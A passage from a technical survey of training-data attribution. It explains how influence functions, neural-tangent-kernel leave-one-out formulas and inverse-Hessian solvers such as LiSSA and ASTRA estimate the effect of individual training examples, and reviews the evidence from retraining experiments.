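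Researchers often check whether the top-ranked documents contain the fact a model has just stated. Sindlinger and colleagues summarise a 2025 study by Ruis and others that used EK-FAC on models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Documents supporting the fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55% of cases. For finding documents that state a fact, BM25, a standard keyword search, also did better than TrackStar, an influence method with a simpler approximation of the curvature.

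But a document can influence a model's output without stating the fact, and only retraining can settle whether it did. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used retraining to test this for grammar. They trained five language models with about 67 million parameters each on Wikipedia text and used EK-FAC to rank the training sentences by their influence on 15 grammatical rules, such as which noun "herself" can refer to. For each rule, they set aside the sentences that directly illustrate it, removed the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences (about 2.5% of the corpus), and retrained from scratch.

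Removing the sentences picked for a rule lowered accuracy on new test sentences more than removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. This held for all 15 rules in all five models, with a median difference of about 12 percentage points. Removing the 60,000 best keyword matches lowered accuracy less than removing the picked sentences, as did removing 60,000 direct illustrations in the five cases where there were enough to try. Removing the sentences picked for a different rule lowered accuracy by a median of only 0.3 points.

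This is much stronger evidence than a list of plausible-looking passages, because the training runs used the same initial weights and data order and differed only in the sentences removed. However, it comes from removing large groups of sentences and training small models. Dai and colleagues also rescaled the scores to keep sentences with large gradients from dominating, and they do not treat a sentence's score as a prediction of the effect of retraining without that sentence alone.

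## The case for influence computed with the neural tangent kernel

An influence function keeps the original network and approximates the effect of removing a training example. The kernel approach instead replaces the network with a kernel regression, where that effect has an exact formula, so all of the error comes from the replacement. Zhang and Zhang develop this approach for one simple kind of network, prove that the error approaches zero as the network gets wider, and compare the results with actual retraining.

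### A network with a simple kernel

Their network has one hidden layer of $m$ units:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{r=1}^{m}a_r\max(0,\,w_r^\top x).$$

Each unit computes a weighted sum of the pixels and outputs it if it is positive, or zero otherwise. This is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The initial weights $w_r(0)$ are random numbers with a small standard deviation $\kappa$. Each $a_r$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random and never changes. Training adjusts only the first layer, to minimise

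$$\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2+\frac\lambda2\sum_{r=1}^{m}\lVert w_r-w_r(0)\rVert^2.$$

The second term is a ridge penalty on the distance from the initial weights, which helps keep the network close to its linearisation. The squared loss makes the kernel's predictions linear in the labels, and freezing the second layer gives the kernel a short formula.

That formula follows from the gradients. The output's gradient with respect to $w_r$ is $a_rx/\sqrt m$ if unit $r$ is active on $x$, and zero otherwise. Since $a_r^2=1$, the inner product of the gradients for two images is $x^\top x'$ times the fraction of units that are active on both. In a very wide layer, this fraction approaches the probability that a random direction has a positive inner product with both images. If the angle between the images is $\varphi$, the probability is $(\pi-\varphi)/2\pi$. For images of length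 one, $x^\top x'=\cos\varphi$, which gives the kernel formula from the first section, $x^\top x'\,(\pi-\arccos(x^\top x'))/2\pi$. With this kernel, one can compute the kernel ridge prediction $k(x)^\top(K+\lambda I)^{-1}y$ from the images and labels without training a network.

### Removing one example

Write $Q=(K+\lambda I)^{-1}$, with $q_i$ for its $i$-th column and $Q_{ii}$ for the $i$-th entry on its diagonal. The prediction without training example $i$ is

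$$f_{-i}(x)=k(x)^\top\Big(Q-\frac{q_iq_i^\top}{Q_{ii}}\Big)y.$$

The correction $q_iq_i^\top/Q_{ii}$ is a rank-one matrix, the product of a column and a row. Subtracting it from $Q$ zeroes the row and column for example $i$ and leaves the inverse for the other $n-1$ examples. Zhang and Zhang take this update from earlier work on Gaussian process regression with data that arrive one point at a time.

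Statisticians have known a closely related result for decades. *Generalization Through the Lens of Leave-One-Out Error* (Bachmann, Hofmann and Lucchi, 2022) credits it to a 1974 paper by Stone and gives a short proof that also explains why the removal formula works. If we fit the model without example $i$, then put the example back with the model's own prediction $f_{-i}(x_i)$ as its label, the model fits that example perfectly. It was already the best fit to the others, so it is also the best fit to the altered dataset. Leaving an example out therefore has the same effect as replacing its label with the prediction from the remaining data.

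Changing a label is easy to analyse, because the prediction is linear in the labels. If $y_i$ changes by some amount, the prediction at $x$ changes by $\alpha_i(x)=k(x)^\top q_i$ times that amount. Hence

$$f_{-i}(x)-f(x)=\alpha_i(x)\,\big(f_{-i}(x_i)-y_i\big).$$

A training example has a large effect on a prediction if the prediction is sensitive to the example's label and the other training examples predict that label badly. An image that closely resembles a thousand others with the same label usually has little influence on any prediction, because the model would have predicted its label without training on it.

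The remaining unknown is $f_{-i}(x_i)$. Setting $x=x_i$ in the last equation and rearranging gives Stone's result:

$$y_i-f_{-i}(x_i)=\frac{y_i-f(x_i)}{1-h_i},\qquad h_i=\alpha_i(x_i).$$

Here $h_i$ is the leverage of example $i$, the sensitivity of the fitted value at $x_i$ to its own label. The right-hand side uses only the model fitted to all the data. It equals $q_i^\top y/Q_{ii}$, and substituting this into the previous equation gives the rank-one formula. With no penalty and an invertible $K$, the fraction becomes zero divided by zero, because the model fits every label exactly and every leverage is 1, but $q_i^\top y/Q_{ii}$ is still defined.

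### One inversion for every training example

The removal formula uses only one column and one diagonal entry of $Q$ for each training example, so a single inversion is enough for all of them. With 5,000 training images, $Q$ has 25 million entries, and the inversion takes on the order of 125 billion operations, which is quick on a modern GPU. For each test image, computing all 5,000 values of $\alpha_i(x)$ then takes about 25 million multiplications, and converting them to influences takes a few more per training image. Refitting the kernel regression without each image in turn would require 5,000 inversions.

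This amount of computation does not depend on the width of the network, but the size of the Hessian does. A two-layer network with 80,000 hidden units and 784 input pixels has about 63 million trainable weights, so its Hessian has about $4\times10^{15}$ entries. The computation does grow quickly with the size of the dataset. For 50,000 images, $Q$ would have 2.5 billion entries and fill 20 gigabytes at double precision, and inverting it would take a thousand times as long as for 5,000.

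A case with two training images is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose the images are at 60 degrees to each other, with labels $+1$ and $-1$. The test image is at 60 degrees to the first and perpendicular to the second, and its true label is $+1$. The kernel values at 0, 60 and 90 degrees are $1/2$, $1/6$ and 0, so with $\lambda=1/2$,

$$K+\lambda I=\begin{pmatrix}1&\tfrac16\\ \tfrac16&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad Q=\frac{1}{35}\begin{pmatrix}36&-6\\-6&36\end{pmatrix},\qquad k(x)=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac16\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

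| Image removed | Prediction | Test loss | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 0.320 | – |
| First (label +1) | 0.000 | 0.500 | +0.180 |
| Second (label −1) | 0.167 | 0.347 | +0.027 |

The second image helps even though it has the opposite label and a kernel value of zero with the test image. It resembles the first image, so its label of $-1$ lowers the fitted value there. The regression compensates by giving the first image a weight of 1.2, instead of the 1 it would get without the second image. A ranking by kernel similarity would give the second image no influence. The inverse matrix accounts for such indirect effects between training examples, much as the inverse Hessian does in an influence function.

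Because the formula is exact for the regression, it gives the correct size of an effect even when the effect is large, as it is here when removing the first image takes away half the data.

### Leave-one-out error in deeper kernels

The algebra works for any kernel, including those of deeper networks. Bachmann and colleagues used the infinite-width NTK of a five-layer fully connected network to estimate how well a model does on new data without setting aside a test set. They averaged the squared leave-one-out errors $y_i-f_{-i}(x_i)$ over the training set. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this average closely followed the test loss for training sets of about 500 to 20,000 images, and also when they replaced a growing share of the labels with random ones.

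They also took four image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and refitted only the top layer on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. This is a regression on fixed features, so the formula applies exactly. For all four classifiers, the leave-one-out accuracy was within 1.2 percentage points of the test accuracy. For ResNet18, the leave-one-out accuracy was 67.5% and the test accuracy was 67.2%.

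These results show that removing examples one at a time gives realistic estimates of a kernel model's average error. But Bachmann and colleagues didn't measure how one training image affects a chosen prediction. In the five-layer experiments, they compared the kernel model's estimates with its own test error, so the results don't show whether a five-layer network of ordinary width would respond to a removal in the same way.

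### What the theorems guarantee

Zhang and Zhang prove that a wide enough two-layer network does respond in the same way. Their first theorem concerns predictions. Choose an error $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$, and suppose that

$$0<\lambda<\sqrt n,\qquad \kappa=O\!\left(\frac{\sqrt\delta\,\lambda\,\varepsilon}{n}\right),\qquad m=\Omega\!\left(\frac{n^8}{\kappa^2\varepsilon^2\delta^4\lambda^6}\right).$$

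The symbols $O$ and $\Omega$ mean "at most" and "at least", up to constant factors. Then, for any test input of length one, the trained network's prediction differs from the kernel's by at most a constant times $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the random initial weights:

$$|f_{\text{nn}}(x)-f_{\text{ntk}}(x)|=O(\varepsilon).$$

The second theorem extends this to influence. If the predictions of both models also stay below some fixed bound, then for any one training example and test example

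$$|I_{\text{nn}}(z_i,z_{\text{test}})-I_{\text{ntk}}(z_i,z_{\text{test}})|=O(\varepsilon).$$

This follows from the first theorem. If the kernel's predictions with and without the example are nearly right, so is its estimate of the difference in test loss.

The proof of the first theorem begins by bounding how far the weights $w_r$ of each hidden unit can move. The training loss starts at order $n$ and never increases, each unit receives only a small share of the gradient, and the penalty pulls the weights back towards their initial values. Each $w_r$ therefore stays within a distance of order $n/(\lambda\sqrt{\delta m})$ of its initial value. A unit changes the kernel only if it switches on or off for some image, and only units that were already close to switching can do so over such a short distance. So the kernel hardly changes, and the network stays close to its linearised model. The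 last step shows that the linearised model is close to the infinite-width kernel regression, provided the network's initial outputs are small.

This last requirement makes the theorem more demanding than it looks. Small initial outputs need a small $\kappa$, but a small $\kappa$ also puts more units close to switching, and the width has to grow to compensate. Substituting the largest allowed $\kappa$ into the condition on $m$ gives a width of order

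$$\frac{n^{10}}{\varepsilon^4\delta^5\lambda^8}.$$

For $n=5{,}000$, the factor $n^8$ in the theorem is about $4\times10^{29}$. A stronger penalty reduces the required width, but even with the strongest one allowed, $\lambda$ close to $\sqrt n$, the theorem requires a width above $10^{22}$, ignoring constants. The error $\varepsilon$ is absolute, so to be useful it has to be smaller than the effect of a single image on the test loss. Halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the required width by 16.

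No one can build such a network. The theorem shows that the error goes to zero as the width grows, but it gives no reason to expect 80,000 hidden units to be enough. Proofs of this kind allow for the worst case at every step, so real networks may converge at much smaller widths, as the kernel did in experiments by Lee and colleagues. The support for the widths that Zhang and Zhang trained is experimental.

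### The comparison with retraining

The experiments used 5,000 training images from two classes at a time, either 7s and 9s from MNIST or cars and planes from CIFAR-10. Zhang and Zhang scaled each image to length one, labelled the classes $+1$ and $-1$, and set $\kappa$ to 0.01. They trained each network for 5,000 steps using all the images at every step, which removes the noise from a random data order. Then they compared the kernel's influence values with leave-one-out retraining for the 40 most influential training images.

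| Hidden units | MNIST, Pearson | MNIST, Spearman | CIFAR-10, Pearson | CIFAR-10, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.977 | 0.934 | 0.968 | 0.858 |
| 20,000 | 0.980 | 0.953 | 0.981 | 0.867 |
| 40,000 | 0.987 | 0.957 | 0.990 | 0.915 |
| 80,000 | 0.996 | 0.973 | 0.996 | 0.961 |

The agreement is very good, and every column improves with width, as the theory predicts. On CIFAR-10, the gap between Pearson's correlation and a perfect 1 shrinks from 0.032 to 0.004, an eightfold fall for an eightfold increase in width. This suggests that most of the remaining disagreement comes from the network's finite width. (The conference version of Zhang and Zhang gives 0.993 for the widest MNIST network where the preprint has 0.996, which doesn't alter the trend.)

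However, the choice of images makes high correlations easier to reach. If 20 of the 40 images help and 20 hurt, an estimator that separated the two groups but ordered the images within each at random would have an average Spearman correlation of 0.75. Its Pearson correlation could be higher if the two groups were far apart. The 0.858 for the narrowest CIFAR-10 network is clearly higher than 0.75, but it is compatible with many errors in the order. Like Koh and Liang's tests, this one provides little evidence about typical training images, for which even a small difference between the network and the kernel could be as large as the influence.

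Zhang and Zhang repeated the comparison on subsets of MNIST and CIFAR-10 with more than two classes, again with 5,000 training images, and report that the results also support their theory. They used strong penalties, $\lambda=4$ for MNIST and $\lambda=10$ for CIFAR-10. For images of length one, the diagonal entries of $K$ are all $1/2$, so its 5,000 eigenvalues add up to 2,500. At most 625 of them can exceed 4, and at most 250 can exceed 10. The penalty therefore outweighs the data in the great majority of directions and holds the network near its starting point, where the kernel approximation should work best.

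The networks were also close to the ideal case. The widest had 16 hidden units per training image, and all had the frozen second layer and squared loss that the theory assumes. Most classifiers have several trained layers and use cross-entropy, a loss based on the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. With cross-entropy, the fitted kernel model isn't linear in the labels, so the exact removal formula doesn't apply. Zhang and Zhang leave deep networks, convolutional networks and non-convex losses to future work, and transformers are even further from the networks their theorems cover.

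The comparison also doesn't show that the kernel outperforms the inverse-Hessian method, because the table has no column for that method. Zhang and Zhang argue for the kernel's advantage separately, by bounding the inverse-Hessian method's error in the infinite-width limit. A two-layer network also favours the inverse-Hessian method, since Basu, Pope and Feizi (2021) found in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* that its estimates are fairly accurate for shallow networks.

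### Influence at any point in training

Solving the training equation for a constant kernel gives the predictions at every moment of training, not only at the end. For training without a penalty, Zhang and Zhang give the prediction at time $t$ as

$$f_t(x)=k(x)^\top K^{-1}\Big(I-\exp\!\big(-\tfrac{2t}{n}K\big)\Big)y.$$

The matrix exponential shrinks the remaining error along each eigenvector of $K$ at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue. For the two training images at 60 degrees, the eigenvalues are $2/3$ and $1/3$. If the images have the same label, the label vector lies along the eigenvector with eigenvalue $2/3$, and training has removed 86% of the error by $t=3$. If the labels are opposite, the label vector lies along the other eigenvector, and training has removed only 63% by then. A kernel model therefore learns what similar images have in common faster than it learns how they differ.

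To find a training image's influence at time $t$, one can compare $f_t(x)$ with the value computed from the other $n-1$ training images. Zhang and Zhang don't give a rank-one shortcut for this comparison, but it still doesn't require training a network. They found that the most influential training image for a given test image often changes as training proceeds.

They then flipped the labels of 40% of the training images and tracked the most influential training image for each of 1,000 test images. Early in training, the most influential image usually had a correct label. Later, it usually had a flipped label, and towards the end the share with flipped labels gradually fell. The first two phases are what the eigenvalues would suggest. A 7 labelled as a 9 conflicts with the many similar images labelled as 7s, so the model fits its label late. Zhang and Zhang attribute the final decline to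 the model having already learned the wrong labels. They also think the experiment explains early stopping, or ending training before the model has fully fitted its data, since stopping early enough avoids the phase in which wrong labels dominate.

An attractive feature of the kernel approach is that it can estimate how a prediction partway through training would have differed if the network had trained without a given image from the start and stopped at the same time. One can also evaluate a damped influence function at an intermediate checkpoint, but it describes a small adjustment to the network at that point. The kernel estimates for intermediate times are less well tested than the influence values at the end of training. Zhang and Zhang's comparison with retrained networks covers fully trained models with a penalty, while the formula for $f_t$ has no penalty.

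### Influential images and complexity

The kernel also helps to explain which images tend to be influential. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, planes with little influence mostly appeared in daylight or at an airport. The influential ones had more varied backgrounds, such as grassland, dusk or midnight. Zhang and Zhang measured this variety by how much a group of images adds to the quantity

$$\sqrt{y^\top K^{-1}y}.$$

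A linearised model whose outputs start at zero must move its parameters some minimum distance to fit every label exactly. This distance also appears in an upper bound on the test error of wide two-layer networks. For one training image with label $+1$, the distance is 1.41. Adding a second image at 60 degrees to the first raises it to 1.73 if the labels match and to 2.45 if they are opposite.

Zhang and Zhang sorted the training images by influence into ten groups, from most harmful to most helpful. The most harmful and most helpful groups added the most to the distance. So the images in both groups make the fitted function more complicated, and we can't distinguish them by complexity alone.

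Part of this pattern follows from the algebra. Without a penalty, removing example $i$ lowers $y^\top K^{-1}y$ by

$$Q_{ii}\,\big(y_i-f_{-i}(x_i)\big)^2,$$

and the same leave-one-out error $y_i-f_{-i}(x_i)$ multiplies $\alpha_i(x)$ in the formula for the change in a prediction. An image whose label the others predict badly therefore tends to score high on both measures, whether it is a correctly labelled plane at midnight or a car labelled as a plane.

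## Why inverse-Hessian-vector products are unstable, and what better solvers repair

The kernel formula inverts $K+\lambda I$, whose eigenvalues are all at least $\lambda$. The Hessian $H$ of an ordinary network has no such lower limit. Each of its eigenvalues $h$ is the curvature of the loss along the corresponding eigenvector, which is a direction in parameter space. An inverse-Hessian-vector product (IHVP), $H^{-1}v$, divides the component of a gradient $v$ along each eigenvector by the corresponding $h$. This division goes wrong when $h$ is zero, close to zero or negative.

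### Flat and downward-curving directions

The Gauss-Newton Hessian of a single-output network must have zero eigenvalues when the network has more parameters than training examples. Each example contributes a matrix of rank one, so $n$ examples give at most $n$ non-zero eigenvalues. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), a paper on training models from preferences, uses the same rank argument. Without the ridge penalty, the Hessian of Zhang and Zhang's widest network would have at most 5,000 non-zero eigenvalues out of about 63 million.

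Zero eigenvalues of the Gauss-Newton matrix do little harm, even though they make the matrix non-invertible. Moving the parameters along the eigenvector of a zero eigenvalue changes none of the training predictions, to first order, so the training gradients have no component in that direction. The solution's component in that direction therefore doesn't affect its inner product with a training gradient. Zero eigenvalues of the full Hessian can do more harm, because they can also arise when positive and negative curvature cancel.

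Tiny eigenvalues cause more trouble because dividing by them magnifies errors, and a solver that works from random batches gets every component slightly wrong. If an eigenvalue $h$ is 0.0001, an error of 0.001 in the gradient becomes an error of 10 in the answer. A deep network's Hessian typically has many eigenvalues near zero and a few very large ones, which makes it ill-conditioned. The largest eigenvalue limits how large a step an iterative solver can take, and the smallest determines how many steps it needs.

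If the Hessian has negative eigenvalues, training stopped somewhere other than a minimum. Dividing by a negative eigenvalue still gives a number, but it doesn't describe how a minimum would shift, because the loss curves downward along that direction. Conjugate gradient also fails, because the quadratic it tries to minimise has no lowest point. In *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026), which traces the outputs of vision-language models to training examples, conjugate gradient on the raw Hessian repeatedly encountered negative curvature and stopped early, and the resulting influence values depended heavily on the path the solver had taken.

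### LiSSA one eigenvalue at a time

If LiSSA used the whole dataset at every step, its recursion would split into a separate calculation for each eigenvector. For a component that starts at 1, with step size 1, the value after $J$ steps is

$$\frac{1-(1-h)^{J+1}}{h}.$$

LiSSA converges to the correct answer, $1/h$, only if $(1-h)^{J+1}$ shrinks to zero. The table gives the values after 5,000 steps, with and without damping.

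| Eigenvalue | Correct answer | LiSSA, no damping | LiSSA, damping 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 33 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 993 | 48 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 3,935 | 50 |
| 0.00001 | 100,000 | 4,878 | 50 |
| −0.01 | −100 | $4\times10^{23}$ | 100 |

At an eigenvalue of 0.0001, LiSSA has recovered only about 39% of the answer, and getting within 1% would take about 46,000 steps. At 0.00001, it has recovered less than 5%. The output still looks converged, because the values in the steep directions have settled and those in the flat directions change very little at each step.

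The error is much worse in the last row, where $h=-0.01$ and each step multiplies the distance from the correct answer by 1.01. After 5,000 steps, that distance has grown by a factor of about $4\times10^{21}$, and the result has the wrong sign. A single direction like this would dominate all the others.

Eigenvalues that are too large also make the recursion diverge. *HyperINF* (2024) notes that the proof that LiSSA converges requires every eigenvalue to be at most 1, and that users often assume a reasonable number of steps will be enough. A smaller step size $\alpha$ meets the requirement but slows convergence in every other direction by the same factor. If the largest eigenvalue is 1,000, $\alpha$ has to be about 0.001, and a direction with $h=0.1$ behaves like the fourth row of the table.

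### What damping changes

Damping $\lambda$ replaces $h$ with $h+\lambda$, so the solver converges to $1/(h+\lambda)$. The damping must exceed the magnitude of the most negative eigenvalue. A value of 0.02 turns the eigenvalue $-0.01$ into $+0.01$, which stops the growth, and all six components in the table converge in well under 5,000 steps.

The cost is that they converge to the wrong values. Damping multiplies each correct component by

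$$\frac{h}{h+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda=0.02$, the solution's component along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.5 keeps 96% of its undamped value, compared with a third for eigenvalue 0.01 and 0.5% for 0.0001. For eigenvalue $-0.01$, the component has the right size but the opposite sign. Once $\lambda$ is much larger than most of the eigenvalues, the result is close to $v/\lambda$ in nearly every direction, and the influence function becomes little more than an inner product of gradients.

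Stopping early has a similar effect. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues show that running the recursion for $J$ steps of size $\alpha$ acts roughly like extra damping of $1/(\alpha J)$. For 5,000 steps of size 1, this is 0.0002, twice the smallest eigenvalue in the table on which LiSSA had made reasonable progress. So someone who takes fewer steps to save time also increases the damping, usually without meaning to.

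The Gauss-Newton matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so it needs less damping than the Hessian. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) still uses the damped Gauss-Newton matrix, an approach that *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) helped to establish. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* found the Gauss-Newton matrix well behaved but impractical to invert at the scale of its experiments. It then tried the empirical Fisher, which is the average of the products $\nabla_\theta L\,\nabla_\theta L^\top$ over a set of examples. That system was easy to solve, but its damped inverse was close to a multiple of the identity matrix outside the directions spanned by those examples, so it did little more there than rescale the plain gradient.

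### The evidence of fragility

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, by Basu, Pope and Feizi, made many researchers doubt influence functions for deep networks. It begins with a small network trained on Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, because the Hessian of such a network can be inverted exactly. For the test flower with the highest loss, Basu, Pope and Feizi took the most influential sixth of the training examples and compared their estimated effects with the effects measured by retraining. Retraining continued from the trained parameters, as in Koh and Liang's test.

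Weight decay, a ridge penalty that pulls the parameters towards zero, raised the Spearman correlation from 0.51 to 0.97 in a network with one hidden layer of five units. Without it, the Hessian was singular, and Basu and colleagues had to add damping of 0.001. Widening the hidden layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. The correlation also fell considerably when the network had eight layers, and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian rose with depth.

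They then repeated the comparison on image classifiers, from a convolutional network with 2,600 parameters, like the one Koh and Liang used, to ResNet50, which has 50 layers. For each network, they took the test image with the highest loss and one with median loss, and the 40 training images most influential for each of the two. The table gives the Spearman correlations.

| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | MNIST, highest loss, no decay | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss, no decay |
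|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.35 | – | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

On MNIST, the estimates are good only for the smallest network. The estimates clearly tend to worsen with depth on both datasets, but the effect of weight decay is unclear. On CIFAR-10, three of the deeper networks had better estimates without it. Basu and colleagues used the same decay of 0.001 for every architecture and suggest that the best value may differ between them. They also suggest that CIFAR-10 gives higher correlations because the networks are less over-parameterised for that harder task.

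The individual correlations are also rough estimates. With 40 training images, the correlation between two unrelated rankings has a standard error of about 0.16, so chance could easily explain the gap between 0.26 and 0.42, but not the one between 0.87 and 0.22.

The correlation depended as much on the choice of images as on the network. For the small convolutional network with weight decay, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images. It also dropped sharply when Basu and colleagues tested training images at the 30th percentile of influence scores instead of the most influential ones, which were the only ones Koh and Liang had tested.

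In their largest-scale test, ResNet50 on ImageNet, Basu and colleagues found correlations below 0.15 for both test images they tried. But when they trained the original model for two more epochs (passes through the data) without removing anything, the loss on one of those images changed by 0.68. Removing one of 1.2 million training images is unlikely to change the loss by nearly that much, so the low correlations are weak evidence that the estimates are inaccurate.

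### Was the test at fault?

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each width and depth, and found that neither width nor depth had a statistically significant effect on the correlation. They attribute the difference from Basu and colleagues' results to the lack of statistical tests in that earlier work. Without such tests, variation between random initialisations might explain the apparent trends.

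This is a fair criticism of the Iris result, but the new experiment differed somewhat from the original. Epifano and colleagues chose the 40 training flowers with the highest loss, not the highest influence. They also computed influence only for the last layer's parameters and retrained only that layer after removing an example. This makes the problem a logistic regression on fixed features, where influence functions should work well however deep the network is. The experiment was therefore unlikely to show much harm from depth, even if depth does harm the estimates for a whole network.

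On larger problems, the two studies mostly agree. With ten repetitions per network on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Epifano and colleagues found a significant correlation only for a small fully connected network on MNIST. Accuracy fell sharply for LeNet and VGG13, even though all the networks had regularisation.

Their more interesting objection is to measuring the effect of a removal by continuing training from the original parameters. On Iris, the test loss changed smoothly after they removed a training example. On MNIST it jumped, which they take to mean that the network had left its original minimum. If so, the measured change includes the effect of moving to a different minimum, which a formula based on the original one can't predict. Basu and colleagues had compared this procedure with retraining from scratch and found similar correlations. That suggests the shortcut matters less, but retraining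 from scratch can also end at a different minimum.

Epifano and colleagues also show that a rank correlation can reveal little about the quality of influence estimates. Two of their networks scored 0.85, but the estimates were proportional to the measured changes in one network and many were far off in the other.

### Choosing LiSSA's settings

Basu and colleagues used LiSSA for the larger networks, at a time when there was no principled way to choose its settings. Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions*, derive the step size, batch size and number of steps from the Gauss-Newton matrix. They use the fact that LiSSA is equivalent to stochastic gradient descent on the quadratic that conjugate gradient minimises, so convergence results for stochastic gradient descent also apply to LiSSA. *Statistical and Computational Guarantees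 for Influence Diagnostics* (2022) also proves this equivalence.

If $h_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue and $\operatorname{Tr}(G)$ is the sum of all the eigenvalues, their recommendations are

$$\alpha=\frac{1}{h_{\max}+\lambda},\qquad \text{batch size}\ \ge\ \frac{2\operatorname{Tr}(G)}{h_{\max}},\qquad J=\frac{2}{\alpha\lambda}.$$

Small batches can make the solver diverge even if it takes many steps and each batch gives an unbiased estimate of the matrix. Suppose a loss has 100 directions and each example curves only one of them, with curvature 100. The average curvature is 1 in every direction, so a step size of 1 seems safe. But a batch of one example leaves the error unchanged in 99 directions and multiplies it by $1-100=-99$ in the remaining one, so the errors grow rapidly. Klochkov and Liu's rule would give a recommended batch size of at least 200 examples here. *Revisiting Data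 Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) states the safest version of the condition, which is that the step size must suit each batch's own matrix and not only the average.

Both $h_{\max}$ and the trace can be estimated from products of the matrix with random vectors, without forming the matrix. Klochkov and Liu did this for five models and calculated the settings for a damping of 5.

| Model | Parameters | Largest eigenvalue | Step size | Smallest batch | Steps |
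|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11 million | 270 | 0.003 | 100 images | 150 |
| ResNet-50 | 25 million | 470 | 0.002 | 5 images | 200 |
| OPT | 1.3 billion | 780 | 0.001 | 30 tokens | 500 |
| Llama-1 | 7 billion | 1,600 | 0.0005 | 50 tokens | 1,000 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 5,600 | 0.0002 | 200 tokens | 2,000 |

These settings are practical. A single passage of text already contains more than 200 tokens, and Klochkov and Liu ran LiSSA for 7-billion-parameter models on four A100 GPUs. For ResNet-18, batches of at least the recommended 100 images converged in fewer steps than the average of ten runs with batches of 10.

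However, the low step counts depend on the heavy damping. Mistral's average eigenvalue is about 0.00008, so its 7 billion eigenvalues add up to roughly 570,000, and at most 115,000 of them can exceed the damping value of 5. The damping therefore outweighs the curvature in more than 99.99% of directions. With damping of 0.005, the same formula gives about two million steps.

Even so, the curvature in the few steep directions had a visible effect. Klochkov and Liu compared the gradients in OPT of ten factual sentences and a paraphrase of each. Unrelated sentences looked more alike under the plain inner product of gradients than under the inner product with the inverse Hessian. Klochkov and Liu suggest that the steepest directions reflect general features of language, such as sentence structure, and that dividing by the curvature leaves more of what is specific to each sentence.

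Klochkov and Liu used 25 training images and 500 test images from ImageNet to check accuracy against the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), the local adjustment that the damped Gauss-Newton formula is supposed to predict. For some training images, the LiSSA values matched the PBRF closely, and for others both were too close to zero to tell whether they matched. But for some of the most influential images the two disagreed. They think this happened because fine-tuning on the adjusted objective moved the model too far for a quadratic approximation. If they are right, no solver for the quadratic could remove the disagreement.

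### Preconditioning with EK-FAC

LiSSA's slow progress comes from using one step size for directions with very different curvature. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues correct for this with an algorithm called ASTRA, which first rescales every direction using the EK-FAC approximation $P$. Each step is

$$r_j=r_{j-1}-\alpha(P+\tilde\lambda I)^{-1}\Big[(\tilde G_j+\lambda I)\,r_{j-1}-v\Big],$$

where $\tilde G_j$ comes from a random batch, and $\tilde\lambda$ is the damping on $P$. The bracket measures how far the current $r$ is from solving the equation. Dividing it by EK-FAC's estimate of the curvature makes the steps long in flat directions and short in steep ones.

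If the true curvature is 0.0001 and EK-FAC estimates it as 0.0002, the effective curvature after rescaling is 0.5. Ignoring damping and batch noise, seven steps of size 1 then bring the error below one per cent, while plain LiSSA needs 46,000. The mistake in EK-FAC's estimate affects only how fast the recursion converges, because the bracket is zero on average when $r$ is the right answer for $G$. If the recursion starts at zero with $\alpha=1$ and the same damping in both places, its first step gives exactly the EK-FAC estimate. Further steps correct the bias from EK-FAC's assumptions.

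In the experiments, ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps. A step size of 0.01 worked for ASTRA in all four settings where Wang, Nguyen and colleagues compared it with plain LiSSA, whose best step size varied from 0.01 to 1. EK-FAC already requires fitting the same matrices, so the extra computation for ASTRA is a few hundred steps per query.

They compared ASTRA's predictions with the results of retraining on 100 random halves of each training set, using the linear datamodeling score (LDS). The models were fully connected networks on four small datasets, the image classifier ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, and GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. ASTRA beat EK-FAC in most of these settings. Its LDS was around 0.5 in many of them, and averaging influence scores across models trained with different random seeds often raised it to 0.6. The biggest improvement was for ResNet-9, where the LDS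 with averaging was 0.6 for ASTRA and 0.25 for EK-FAC. EK-FAC makes additional assumptions for convolutional layers, such as that derivatives at different positions in an image are uncorrelated, so ASTRA had more bias to remove.

This is the best evidence that inaccurate IHVPs caused some of the bad results. Both methods used the same trained models, formula and damping, so the difference comes from how accurately they solved the equation.

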